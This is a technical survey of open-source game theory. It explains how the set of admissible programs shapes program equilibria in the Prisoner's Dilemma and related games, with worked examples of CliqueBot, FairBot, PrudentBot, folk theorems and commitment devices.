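# How the choice of admissible programs drives conclusions in open-source game theory

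## Games played by programs that read each other's code

Open-source game theory is the study of games played by computer programs that can read each other's source code before they act. The programs may represent trading software, smart contracts, or institutions with public bylaws. The field's best-known results concern the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which standard theory predicts that two players who meet once will both refuse to cooperate, although both would gain if they did. Programs that read each other's code can cooperate in this game without giving either player a reason to switch programs. How general such a result is depends on which programs the players may submit, and researchers have allowed quite different sets of programs.

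In an unpublished 1984 paper, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*, the economist Preston McAfee described a program that recognises its own code. Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, imagined players as Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, that exchange complete descriptions of themselves before play. He still regarded cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational, as Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) point out in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, took up Binmore's suggestion and reached McAfee's result independently. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, presented the construction as a "machine game", and Tennenholtz (2004) named the central concept in *Program Equilibrium*. The name "open-source game theory" appears in the title of a 2019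 article by Andrew Critch, and Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, use it for the whole field.

### The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). With the payoffs that Oesterheld (2022) uses in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, the game looks like this (player 1's payoff stands first in each cell):

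| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays C | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 plays D | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Player 1 gets one more by defecting in either case, so defection strictly dominates cooperation, and the same is true for player 2. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing alone. Each player gets 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. Most results below depend only on the order of the four payoffs, but their exact sizes matter when programs act at random.

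In 1966, Anatol Rapoport argued that two perfectly rational players in the same situation should cooperate. In his argument, they will reason the same way and reach the same answer, so the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation is better. Howard found this argument unusual and did not want to settle the questions it raises about free will and backwards causation. Howard instead replaced the players with programs, since one can check whether two programs are alike.

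### The program game

A program game can be built on any ordinary game, called the base game. Each player submits a program instead of an action. A computer runs each program with the opponent's source code as input, and the output is that player's action in the base game. We write p₁(p₂) for the output of program p₁ when its input is the source code of p₂. The two actions are p₁(p₂) and p₂(p₁), and player i receives uᵢ(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)), where uᵢ is the player's payoff function in the base game. Recent work, such as *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), calls this an "open-source game".

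Each program reads and reacts to the full code that will produce the other's action. The two actions take effect simultaneously, as in any one-shot game, so neither program reacts to an action already taken.

Rubinstein gives a set-theoretic reason for limiting players to programs instead of allowing any rule that assigns a response to each possible opponent. If every such rule counted as a possible player, the set of players would have to contain a separate member for every way of responding to all its members, and no set is that large. Algorithms avoid this problem because each is a finite text, and all finite texts can be put in a single numbered list. But this excludes most conceivable response rules, so even the most permissive program game restricts what a player can be.

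A program may also never halt, and the payoff table doesn't cover that case. Tennenholtz avoids the problem by using a programming language without loops, so every program halts. Howard limits the running time or the number of steps. Rubinstein gives each player a default action that applies if the machine never produces a legitimate answer, and Oesterheld allows the same approach with D as the default. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, leave the payoffs undefined in such cases and compare a program only with alternatives that halt.

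The choice of default action, which a player is assigned if its machine never halts, can change a conclusion. Rubinstein considers the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to choose the same action, a or b, but disagree about which is better. If b is the default for both, there is a machine that plays a best response to every possible opponent. It computes what the opponent will do against it and does the same. If the opponent never halts, the copying machine doesn't either, so both players are assigned b and their actions match. If the two players have different defaults, no machine can play a best response to every opponent.

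### How a program can refer to its own code

Many of the programs in this literature need their own source code. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself must compare the opponent's code with its own, and a program that predicts how the opponent will respond to it must use its own code as the opponent's input. But no text can contain a complete copy of itself as a proper part, because the whole is always longer than the part.

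Howard avoids this problem by using quotation. The program consists of a list of instructions followed by the same list in quotation marks. The instructions are to check that the first half of the opponent's text matches the quoted list and that the rest is the same list in quotation marks. Only an identical program passes both checks, and the quoted list never has to contain a quotation of itself. Howard's appendix prints a BASIC version with eighteen lines of instructions, the same eighteen lines stored as data, and an END statement.

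Programmers call a program that reproduces its own text a quine. Kleene's recursion theorem, a result of computability theory, lets one write any program as though it had access to its own code. The diagonal lemma similarly lets formulas of arithmetic refer to themselves. So Cooper and colleagues' assumption that every program has access to its own source gives programs no new abilities in principle.

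### Program equilibrium, constant programs and unexploitability

A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different program from the admissible class, the set of programs that players may submit. For player 1 this means that, for every admissible program q,

u₁(q(p₂), p₂(q)) ≤ u₁(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)),

and the matching condition holds for player 2. It is a Nash equilibrium of the program game.

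The inequality shows why the dominance argument can fail when players choose programs. In the base game, switching from C to D doesn't affect the opponent's action, so it raises a player's payoff from 3 to 4 if the opponent cooperates. Switching programs may also change the opponent's action, because the opponent's program reads the new code. The player's payoff can then fall from 3 to 1.

Constant programs ignore their input. The Prisoner's Dilemma has two, CooperateBot and DefectBot, and a program game restricted to them is the same as the base game. A pair of DefectBots is always a program equilibrium, since no program can earn more than 1 against an opponent that always defects. More generally, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that if a pair of pure strategies is a Nash equilibrium of the base game,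 the corresponding constant programs are a program equilibrium. Access to source code can therefore add cooperative equilibria, but it does not remove mutual defection as an equilibrium.

Barasz and colleagues call a program X unexploitable if there is no program Y such that X cooperates with Y while Y defects against X. DefectBot is trivially unexploitable, while CooperateBot is not. The property rules out the payoff of 0 but guarantees nothing more. It is much more useful in a program that also cooperates with copies of itself, because two copies of such a program are in equilibrium. If one player switches to a program that defects, the unexploitable opponent defects too, and the deviator gets 1. If the new program cooperates, the deviator gets at most 3, which the original program was already earning. This argument assumes that "no program Y" covers every program the players could submit.

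### Comparing, proving and running

The simplest way for a program to use its opponent's code is to compare it with a stored text. Tennenholtz traces this possibility to John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Comparison treats the opponent's program only as a file. For example, CliqueBot cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise, without working out what the opponent would do. The check takes little computation and always finishes, but an extra space in the opponent's code can change the result.

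A program can instead look for a proof about the opponent's behaviour. This requires a formal proof system, usually Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, in which one can encode statements about what a program outputs. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it. Critch and colleagues write the search as code that generates strings of symbols in alphabetical order, passes each to a proof checker, and stops at the first valid proof or when the strings reach a set length k. A proof that DefectBot defects takes more than ten characters to write down, so a search with k = 10 fails to find it, while a billion characters is ample. A search without any limit is an idealisation, since no algorithm can decide in general whether a statement has a proof. Provided the proof system proves only true statements, a program that cooperates only after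 proving the opponent's cooperation is unexploitable, and it makes no difference how the opponent's code is written or in which programming language.

The remaining option is to run the opponent's program and observe its output. This doesn't require understanding the code, which is an advantage against a program such as a large neural network, since it may be impossible to prove anything about its output, as Cooper and colleagues note. But suppose both players submit programs that start by running the other one. To find p₂(p₁), program p₁ starts a copy of p₂ reading p₁. That copy starts by running p₁ on p₂, which starts by running p₂ on p₁, and so on. No run ever returns an answer, because each is waiting for the one inside it. Howard described this regress in 1988. A time limit ends the computation but doesn't determine what a program should do when time runs out. The ε-grounded FairBot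 cooperates without simulating its opponent with a small probability ε and simulates it otherwise, so the chain of simulations eventually stops.

Two proof-searching programs seem to face the same circle, with each one's cooperation hanging on a proof of the other's. Here logic supplies a way out that simulation lacks. Write □P for the arithmetical statement "P has a proof in PA", and ⊢ for "proves". Löb's theorem is then:

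if PA ⊢ (□P → P), then PA ⊢ P.

By Löb's theorem, if a system such as Peano arithmetic (PA) proves "if P is provable in the system, then P is true", it also proves P. Anyone who trusts PA believes this implication for every P, but PA can prove it only when it also proves P.

Löb's theorem limits what PA can prove even about DefectBot, whose code is a single instruction. Let P be the false statement "DefectBot cooperates". If PA could prove that P has no proof, it could also prove □P → P, because a conditional with a false first half is true. Löb's theorem would then yield a proof of P. So PA, if it is consistent, cannot prove that P is unprovable. Barasz and colleagues therefore sometimes let their programs use a stronger system, PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent. PA+1 can prove that P has no proof in PA. Löb's theorem also helps programs cooperate. A program that cooperates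 whenever it finds a certain proof makes a statement of the form "if this is provable, I cooperate" true by construction, which is most of what the theorem's premise requires.

### The parts of an admissible class

Programs are the strategies of the program game, so, as Tennenholtz remarks, the game has no definition until someone says which programs are available. That means settling what a program may read and compute as well as what it may look like. Existing work differs on nearly every point:

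| Work | Programs | Failure to halt | Randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennenholtz | loop-free code with text comparison | impossible | programs output probabilities |
| Rubinstein | Turing machines | default action | none |
| Barasz and colleagues | formulas of arithmetic | does not arise for the agents studied | none |
| Cooper and colleagues | programs that receive random sequences | payoffs undefined | private or shared |
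| Duclaux and colleagues | a finite set that includes the constant programs | excluded | players may randomise over programs |

A program's access to its opponent's code can be syntactic or behavioural. With syntactic access, it can respond to any feature of the text, even spacing. With behavioural access, it must treat two opponents alike whenever they provably act the same way against every program. CliqueBot is therefore admissible in a syntactic class but not in a behavioural one.

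One program may have more computing power than the other. Howard imagines fast programs that always have time to calculate what a slow opponent will play against them, and that then play the same move. A slow program does best to cooperate with such an opponent, since it gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If programs only have to stop eventually, rather than within a fixed time limit, there is no fastest program, because for any program that simulates its opponents for N steps, another can simulate for longer.

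A player may pick a program at random, or the program may make random choices when it runs. Programs may use separate sources of randomness or share one. Cooper and colleagues show that sharing a source affects which payoffs simulating programs can sustain in equilibrium.

Halting has to be checked for the class as a whole, because whether a program halts can depend on its opponent. A program that runs its opponent, for example, halts against DefectBot but not against a copy of itself. Duclaux and colleagues therefore require a "mutually halting" set, in which every program halts against every other. They also require the set to contain the constant programs, including DefectBot. Without DefectBot, a pair of programs might count as an equilibrium only because the rules exclude the most obvious way to exploit them.

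## What adding programs to the class can change

Leaving out programs other than DefectBot can also make a pair look like an equilibrium. Suppose players can at first submit only CooperateBot or DefectBot, and then CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, becomes available. Each row below gives a program's payoff against each of the three possible opponents.

| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against CliqueBot |
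|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Without CliqueBot, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Adding it creates a second, in which both players submit CliqueBot, because a player facing CliqueBot earns 3 by submitting CliqueBot and at most 1 by submitting anything else. A new program can be paired with itself or with any program already in the class, and some of these pairs may be equilibria.

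A new program is also a new way to deviate. If CooperateBot were the only admissible program, two CooperateBots would be in equilibrium because neither player would have an alternative. Adding CliqueBot breaks that equilibrium, since CliqueBot earns 4 against CooperateBot. The payoffs of existing pairs don't change, because each program's action depends only on its own code and its opponent's. An equilibrium is therefore lost only when a new program earns more against one of its members than the equilibrium pays. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a finite class always has an equilibrium, provided players may pick their programs at random. This follows from Nash's existence theorem for finite games.

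Adding a program can change which of the existing programs earns more, even if the equilibria stay the same. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. PrudentBot also requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues show that the two cooperate with each other and with copies of themselves, so in a population of FairBots and PrudentBots everyone earns 3. Now add CooperateBot. FairBot cooperates with it and earns 3, while PrudentBot defects and earns 4. No new equilibrium appears, because in every pair that includes CooperateBot one of the players can gain by switching. The old equilibria also remain, because a player who switches to CooperateBot earns 3 against FairBot and 0 against PrudentBot, which is never more than the 3 they already earn.

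The population still changes under replicator dynamics, a model in which a program's share grows when it earns more than the average. If each of the three programs starts with a third of the population, PrudentBot initially averages 3⅓, FairBot 3 and CooperateBot 2. CooperateBot eventually dies out. The ratio of PrudentBots to FairBots plus a third of the ratio of CooperateBots to FairBots stays at 4/3 throughout, so four PrudentBots remain for every three FairBots. Without CooperateBot, equal shares of PrudentBot and FairBot would have stayed equal.

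### Equilibria that survive every enlargement

Let (p₁, p₂) be an equilibrium that pays the players v₁ and v₂. It remains an equilibrium in every larger class exactly when, for every program q, admissible or not,

u₁(q(p₂), p₂(q)) ≤ v₁ and u₂(p₁(q), q(p₁)) ≤ v₂.

If some program q violates one of these inequalities, adding q to the class gives a player a reason to switch to it. If none does, no larger class can contain a profitable deviation. This assumes that any program may be added. If the rules require every program to halt against every other, a program that would break the equilibrium may be inadmissible because it runs forever against some third program.

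The test depends on the most that any opponent could earn against each program in the pair. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two programs that cooperate with each other pass if this maximum is 3 for both. An unexploitable program always meets this condition because it never cooperates with a defector. If it also cooperates with its own copy, the two form an equilibrium that remains one no matter which programs are added to the class.

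CliqueBot and FairBot both qualify. A player who makes any change to their code drops to 1 or less against CliqueBot, but a player facing FairBot can switch to CooperateBot and still earn 3.

A program is unexploitable only if no program can exploit it, including programs outside the class for which unexploitability was first proved. Modal agents, for example, are programs that choose their actions based only on what can be proved about how their opponent acts toward them and toward simpler modal agents. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, a modal agent named by Barasz and colleagues, but a program outside that class can.

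A program can also pass without being unexploitable. Against the ε-grounded FairBot, DefectBot earns 4 with probability ε, when no simulation takes place, and 1 otherwise. Its average is 1 + 3ε, which is no more than 3 if ε is at most 2/3. Oesterheld uses the same limit on ε in a theorem about four kinds of program, including the ε-grounded FairBot and the FairBot with bounded proof length. Against each of the four, the best response achieves mutual cooperation and nothing better. Any two of them cooperate with each other, so every pairing is an equilibrium. The limit on ε depends on the payoffs. If defecting against a cooperator gave 10 instead of 4, DefectBot would average 1 + 9ε, and ε could be no higher than 2/9.

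### Mutual defection survives too

Two DefectBots also pass the test, so mutual defection is an equilibrium of every class that contains DefectBot. No theorem can prove that cooperation is the only equilibrium unless it excludes DefectBot and every other program that always defects. This exclusion is hard to defend, because DefectBot is a single instruction and doesn't need to read its opponent's source code.

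Players won't necessarily end up at mutual defection, even though it remains an equilibrium. A player facing DefectBot loses nothing by submitting FairBot instead of DefectBot, because FairBot also defects in that match and earns 1. Once one player has switched, the other can raise their payoff from 1 to 3 by switching too. If a share x of a population is FairBots and the rest are DefectBots, FairBot averages 1 + 2x and DefectBot averages 1. Under replicator dynamics, FairBot therefore takes over from any starting share above zero.

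### No program is best against every opponent

Barasz and colleagues show that no program does at least as well as every other program against every opponent. Such a program would have been a safe choice in any class. For any program X, let Y be the program that defects against X and cooperates with everyone else. X earns at most 1 against Y, while every other program earns at least 3. Even when X is DefectBot, a copy of it with one extra space in its code does better, earning 4 against Y.

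Behavioural programs treat two opponents alike if the opponents provably act alike. Admitting only these programs is one way to try to rule out Y, which recognises X by its code, but a similar problem arises among modal agents, all of which are behavioural. Barasz and colleagues state that if two modal agents ever act differently against a modal agent, there is a third that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Against this third agent, the first earns at least 2 more than the second. Against any other opponent, it earns at most 4 less. So if the third agent makes up more than two-thirds of a population, the first has the higher average, whatever the rest of the population is. By the same argument with the two swapped, the second has the higher average in a population with enough copies of some other agent, so changing the population can reverse their ranking.

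Barasz and colleagues do not expect agents that reward and punish in such arbitrary ways to arise naturally. They consider PrudentBot good enough against the modal agents one would expect to meet. They had no formal version of this judgement, which in effect restricts the class further.

### Optimal play between Turing machines

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a machine can pick the dominant action without predicting anything, but other games require a prediction. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match while the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic machines, and each correctly predicts the other from its code and plays to win. If the first plays heads, the second plays tails, but the first predicts this and plays tails too. No pair of actions is consistent with both predictions being correct.

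Binmore concluded that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while also playing the game. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) add in *Reflective Oracles* that giving machines more computing power in the obvious way, with a halting oracle, doesn't solve the problem. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that reports whether any ordinary Turing machine halts. It lets a machine predict ordinary machines but not, in general, other machines that have the oracle.

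Two economists obtained formal results about such machines, Luca Anderlini in *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games* (*Theory and Decision*, 1990) and Canning in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium* (1992). Church's thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out any procedure that counts as a computation. Barasz and colleagues describe both results as showing that optimal play is impossible for Turing machines with access to each other's source code.

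Canning also shows that restricting the domain of games and opponents can recover rational play. The players use computable algorithms, and each knows the other's. If the games belong to a certain subset of solvable games and the opponents also use rational algorithms, rational play is possible and leads to a Nash equilibrium. It is possible on many other domains too, but each needs its own algorithm, and no single algorithm is rational on all of them. The restriction on opponents excludes machines built to defeat a prediction, but it also means that the theorem gives a player no reason to expect a rational opponent.

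A class that admits only machines whose actions are best responses excludes every program that ever cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the game's only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. One excluded program is CliqueBot, which cooperates with its copy even though defecting would earn 4 against the copy's action. CliqueBot's action is therefore irrational, but it is still the optimal program to choose against CliqueBot, since no other program earns more than 1.

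Fallenstein and colleagues change what machines can compute instead of restricting the opponents in this way. Their reflective oracle answers questions of the form "is the probability that machine M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M may use the same oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. A machine can then query the oracle about whether it will output 1 and do the opposite without contradiction, because the oracle can give each answer half the time.

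Machines that use a reflective oracle to choose the action with the highest expected payoff always play a Nash equilibrium, and for every Nash equilibrium, some reflective oracle leads them to play it. In Matching Pennies, they each play heads half the time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they defect, because each one compares its two actions while holding the opponent's action fixed.

Nachbar and Zame's *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* shows that in repeated games, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, some computable strategies have no computable best response. In the one-shot program game, every opponent has a best response if programs are deterministic and always halt, because there are only four possible payoffs. But no algorithm can find a best response to every opponent. For example, an opponent might cooperate only if some machine M halts within as many steps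 as the player's program has characters. If M halts, the best response is a program that defects and is long enough to make the opponent cooperate. An algorithm that could always find the best response would therefore solve the halting problem.

### Four claims about cooperation

Whether two FairBots cooperate with each other depends only on those two programs, so adding others to the class can't change the result. Proving that they do requires showing that both programs give an answer and working out what it is, which can be difficult when each one's action depends on a proof about the other's. But cooperation between two programs doesn't make either a good choice, since two CooperateBots also cooperate.

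The claim that two FairBots are in equilibrium covers every program a player might submit instead. The survival test applies to such claims, and this one passes. Passing doesn't show that players would reach this equilibrium, since two DefectBots are also in equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues make the same point about repeated games, where the existence of cooperative equilibria doesn't explain how players come to coordinate on one.

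FairBot's average score in a population depends on the other programs and their shares. It averages 3 among FairBots and PrudentBots. A lone FairBot among CliqueBots averages 1, because they defect against any code that differs from their own. A high tournament score therefore reflects the other entrants as well as FairBot, and new entrants can change the ranking without changing any equilibrium.

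A claim that a population will come to cooperate must also specify how shares change and where they start. FairBot takes over a population that otherwise contains only DefectBots. But once the DefectBots are gone, CooperateBot earns 3 among FairBots, the same as they do, so its share can rise by chance. If CooperateBots reach a share c of the population, a newly arrived DefectBot averages 4c + (1 − c) = 1 + 3c. When c is above 2/3, this is more than the 3 everyone else was earning, so DefectBot can spread again, even though two FairBots are in equilibrium in every class. A population of CliqueBots doesn't have this weakness, because a CooperateBot that enters it earns 0.

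## Programs that compare source code

CliqueBot treats its opponent's program purely as text. In Tennenholtz's programming language, it takes three lines. Programs in this language can refer to the two submitted files as P1 and P2, so CliqueBot doesn't need to store a copy of its own code. The first line compares the files and, if they are identical, outputs (1, 0), meaning it cooperates with probability 1 and defects with probability 0. The second line outputs (0, 1) otherwise, and the third ends the program.

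Two CliqueBots pass the survival test because any program with a different text, even one with unlimited computing power, earns at most 1 against them.

### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

Text comparison can support many other outcomes, in any finite game. A set of payoffs is feasible if the players can produce it on average when each picks an action at random, independently of the others. Player i's threat point is

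mᵢ = min over s₋ᵢ of max over sᵢ of uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ),

where sᵢ is player i's strategy and s₋ᵢ the strategies of everyone else, all possibly random. It is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold player i if player i replies as well as possible. A payoff is individually rational if it is at least this high. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the threat point is 1, because an opponent who defects leaves a choice between 0 and 1.

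Tennenholtz's theorem states that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly the feasible and individually rational ones. Economists call such results folk theorems, after a similar one for repeated games, where players deter defection by threatening to punish it in later rounds. Program games don't need later rounds because the programs themselves contain the punishment.

The proof that a given set of payoffs is an equilibrium has all players submit the same program. It lists the strategy that each player should use and, for each possible deviator, the strategies with which the others hold that player to the threat point. Each copy looks up which player it represents, so identical programs can play different strategies, and compares the other players' programs with its own. If they all match, it plays its player's agreed strategy. If player i's program differs, it plays its player's strategy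 for punishing player i, who then gets at most mᵢ and gains nothing by deviating.

An unequal split of the gains in the Prisoner's Dilemma works the same way. If player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q, their average payoffs are 1 + 3q − p and 1 + 3p − q. Suppose both submit a program that defects unless the files match, and if they match, cooperates half the time as player 1 and always as player 2. With p = ½ and q = 1, player 1 averages 3.5 and player 2 averages 1.5. Either would get at most 1 by submitting anything else, so neither has a reason to switch. This remains true even if player 1 cooperates only a third of the time, which gives player 1 an average of 3⅔ and player 2 exactly 1.

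The equilibrium payoffs fill a four-sided region with corners at (1, 1), (3⅔, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 3⅔). Someone who knows only that both players are rational and can compare code can therefore rule out payoffs below 1, but can't predict cooperation, let alone an even split. Admitting more programs doesn't narrow the region, since all these equilibria pass the survival test. A sharper prediction requires either a class of programs that can't compare text or information about how the players settle on a text.

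The unequal splits also require programs that can output probabilities. If programs are deterministic and players don't randomise over them, only the four payoff pairs in the original table are possible. Of these, only mutual cooperation and mutual defection give both players at least 1.

Peters and Szentes (2009), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, point out that the theorem shows everything above the threat points is possible but does not rule out equilibria that give some player less. With two players, constant programs rule out such equilibria. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player has a random mix of actions that guarantees them the threat point on average, whatever the opponent does, and a program can always output that mix. With three or more players, the best constant program may guarantee less than the threat point.

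### The cost of requiring an exact match

Suppose two players each write a CliqueBot, and one of them adds a comment, which the computer ignores. The programs now defect against each other, and each player earns 1. This pair is not an equilibrium, since either player could earn 3 by submitting the other's text. The players want their programs to match but have infinitely many texts to choose from. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, considers the exact-copy equilibrium unlikely in practice.

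Exact matching is a much greater obstacle when the players have never been in contact. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with a huge stock of contracts, where a sale takes effect only if both sign the same one. Without communication they would hardly ever pick the same contract, but even a non-binding conversation makes agreement fairly likely. Similarly, one player could send the other a program file to submit.

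A program could instead carry a list of acceptable texts. Its author must then work out which programs will cooperate in return. Adding the original CliqueBot to the list would be a mistake, because CliqueBot defects against any text that differs from its own, so the new program would cooperate and earn 0. Barasz and colleagues object that a list leaves all the reasoning about partners outside the program. A list also excludes any suitable partner written after it was finished.

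A program could ignore comments and spaces when it compares source code, but renaming a variable would still break the match. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach*, consider a program that cooperates whenever the two texts have the same meaning, but no algorithm can decide in general whether they do.

### Commitment devices and randomisation

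Kalai and colleagues replace programs with commitment devices, which need not involve code. Each player has a set of devices, and a rule gives the resulting actions for every pair of devices. In one example, a divorcing couple faces a Prisoner's Dilemma and may hire lawyers. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than any other choice and is sometimes better.

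This makes cooperation look safer than it does with CliqueBot, but only because the model has a single flexible type. If there were two types and each cooperated only with its own type, a client would again have to guess which type the other side had hired.

In this model each device is deterministic, but players may choose their devices at random. In Tennenholtz's model, programs output probabilities and each player picks a single program. The difference matters in a game that Kalai and colleagues use, in which a trend setter and a copier can each fight in one of two styles or relinquish. The trend setter's payoff is listed first.

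| | Copier: style A | Copier: style B | Copier: relinquish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend setter: style A | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 10, 0 |
| Trend setter: style B | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 10, 0 |
| Trend setter: relinquish | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

The players would do best to toss a coin to decide who relinquishes, which gives each an average of 5. Under Tennenholtz's theorem they randomise independently, so sometimes both fight and sometimes both relinquish. The highest equal payoff is then 3⅛, which they get if each fights with probability ⅝ and picks a style at random.

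With commitment devices, the players can reach 5 each without a shared coin. Each device contains a plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the plans are the same, the devices add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. Under a suitable plan, the copier relinquishes if the result is below ½, and otherwise the trend setter does. With the numbers 0.7 and 0.6, for example, the sum is 1.3 and the result is 0.3, so the copier relinquishes. If either player draws their number uniformly at random, the result is uniform whatever number the other submits, so the other cannot bias the lottery.

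If the plans differ, both devices use their fallback actions. Each player has already picked style A or B at random as the fallback, which holds a deviating opponent to an average payoff of 2. This payoff is the threat point for both players.

The result depends on excluding some devices. If the trend setter could submit a device that read the copier's fallback action, it could pick the opposite style and earn 3 instead of 2 by deviating. An outcome that pays the trend setter 2.5 would then no longer be an equilibrium, although the one that pays 5 still would be. Kalai and colleagues exclude such devices to simplify their proof and say that more natural sets of devices could also work.

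They also require every set to include a neutral device for each action, and the opponent's device must be unable to tell these neutral devices apart. A player can therefore always play the original game without making a commitment, and no equilibrium can give a player less than the threat point.

### Contracts written in the language of arithmetic

Peters and Szentes object to choosing a set of contracts to suit the desired result. For example, two states might each be willing to exempt the other's residents from tax if the other did the same. A modeler could allow only fixed tax rates and a special "reciprocal contract", then observe that signing it is an equilibrium. In their view, this does little more than declare the reciprocal contract the only feasible one. They instead fix a formal language first, allow every contract it can express, and prove that reciprocal contracts are among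 them.

Every text in the language has a code number. A contract is a function, definable in arithmetic, from the code numbers of the other contracts to the actions that its signer may take. To build a reciprocal contract, start with a template that contains a blank x:

cₓ(n) = C if n is the code of the text obtained by putting the number x into the blank of text number x, and D otherwise.

Filling the blank with the template's own code number produces a contract that looks for the template with that number filled in, which is the contract's own text. This contract is CliqueBot, so CliqueBot can be built within the language and doesn't have to be added to it.

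In the basic version, players do not randomise. An outcome is an equilibrium if and only if it gives each player at least what they could get by replying to the others' most damaging single action. A player can secure this by signing a contract that leaves every action open. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only mutual cooperation and mutual defection qualify. In the fighting game, each player can secure 3, because a player who knows the other's style can choose the better reply. No cell of the table gives both players 3, so the game has no equilibrium of this kind. If players may randomise over contracts, they can reach the same kind of correlated payoffs as with commitment devices, provided all the probabilities are rational numbers.

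Definable functions include many that no computer can calculate, so halting isn't an issue. They also include a contract that cooperates whenever the other contract describes a particular function, however it is worded. Added comments therefore don't prevent cooperation, but there is no general procedure a judge could use to check whether the other contract describes that function.

When players have private information, reciprocal contracts achieve less than a central designer could by setting the rules for everyone. A player's choice of contract can reveal what they know, and an opponent's contract can respond to that choice.

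### Paying for computation time

*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) admits every Turing machine, including those that never halt. Fortnow multiplies each player's payoff by δᵗ, where t is the number of steps their program takes and δ is slightly below 1. A player whose program never halts gets 0. Fortnow suggests a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹². With that δ, a CliqueBot that needs a million steps to compare the files loses about three millionths of a point. Immediate defection would give a higher payoff only if the comparison took more than a trillion steps.

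Players may choose programs at random, but the programs themselves are deterministic. As with commitment devices, the players can combine random numbers stored in their programs to correlate their actions. The punishment is harsher, though, because a program that detects the wrong text runs the opponent's program to determine its action and then picks the most damaging reply. In the fighting game, the copier's program would match whatever style a deviating trend setter chose, leaving the trend setter with a payoff of 1. A deviator who tries to simulate the punishing program in return causes an endless regress and gets 0.

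Although the base game is the same, a deviating trend setter can therefore guarantee itself at least 3 in the basic contract model, 2 with Tennenholtz's programs or the commitment devices, and 1 with Fortnow's programs. Fortnow's model is the only one of these in which a lottery that pays the trend setter 1.5 and the copier 2.5 on average can be an equilibrium, up to a small loss for computing time.

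Reducing payoffs as computation time increases also removes some equilibria. In another of Fortnow's games, one action guarantees player 1 a payoff of 1. Tennenholtz's theorem allows an equilibrium with payoffs of 1 for player 1 and 3 for player 2. But if reading code reduces payoffs even slightly, player 1 does better by playing the safe action immediately. Player 2 can then change actions without being punished, so no equilibrium has payoffs close to (1, 3). Fortnow's theorem excludes such cases by requiring that both players be able to get strictly more than they could after deviating.

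### Conditions on actions instead of text

Van der Hoek and colleagues let a program's choice depend on what the other player does rather than on the other program's text. A player might submit "I cooperate if and only if he does". An outcome is coherent if each player's action satisfies that player's condition. Two players can cooperate even if they word equivalent conditions differently, so their programs no longer have to match exactly.

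However, the conditions may not determine the outcome. If both players submit "I cooperate if and only if he does", mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both coherent. If one player promises to match the other's action and the other promises to do the opposite, no outcome is coherent. Other pairs of conditions allow three outcomes or all four. Checking whether any coherent outcome exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Barasz and colleagues object that such conditions are not an algorithm, since an algorithm must produce one definite action.

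Payoffs, and therefore equilibria, are undefined until someone adds a rule for choosing among the coherent outcomes. Suppose players can submit only "cooperate", "defect" or "I cooperate if and only if he does". If both submit the third program, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both coherent. If the rule selects mutual cooperation, this pair of programs is an equilibrium that pays each player 3. If the rule selects mutual defection, each player earns 1 and could get 3 by switching to "cooperate", so the pair is not an equilibrium. The only equilibrium in that case is for both players to submit "defect".

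## Modal agents: cooperation by unlimited proof search

FairBot cooperates if and only if PA *proves* that its opponent cooperates, which differs slightly from "I cooperate if and only if he does". When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation is the only outcome consistent with both of their conditions. FairBot is a modal agent, a class that Barasz and colleagues define so that any two members have exactly one outcome against each other, which can be found by a short calculation.

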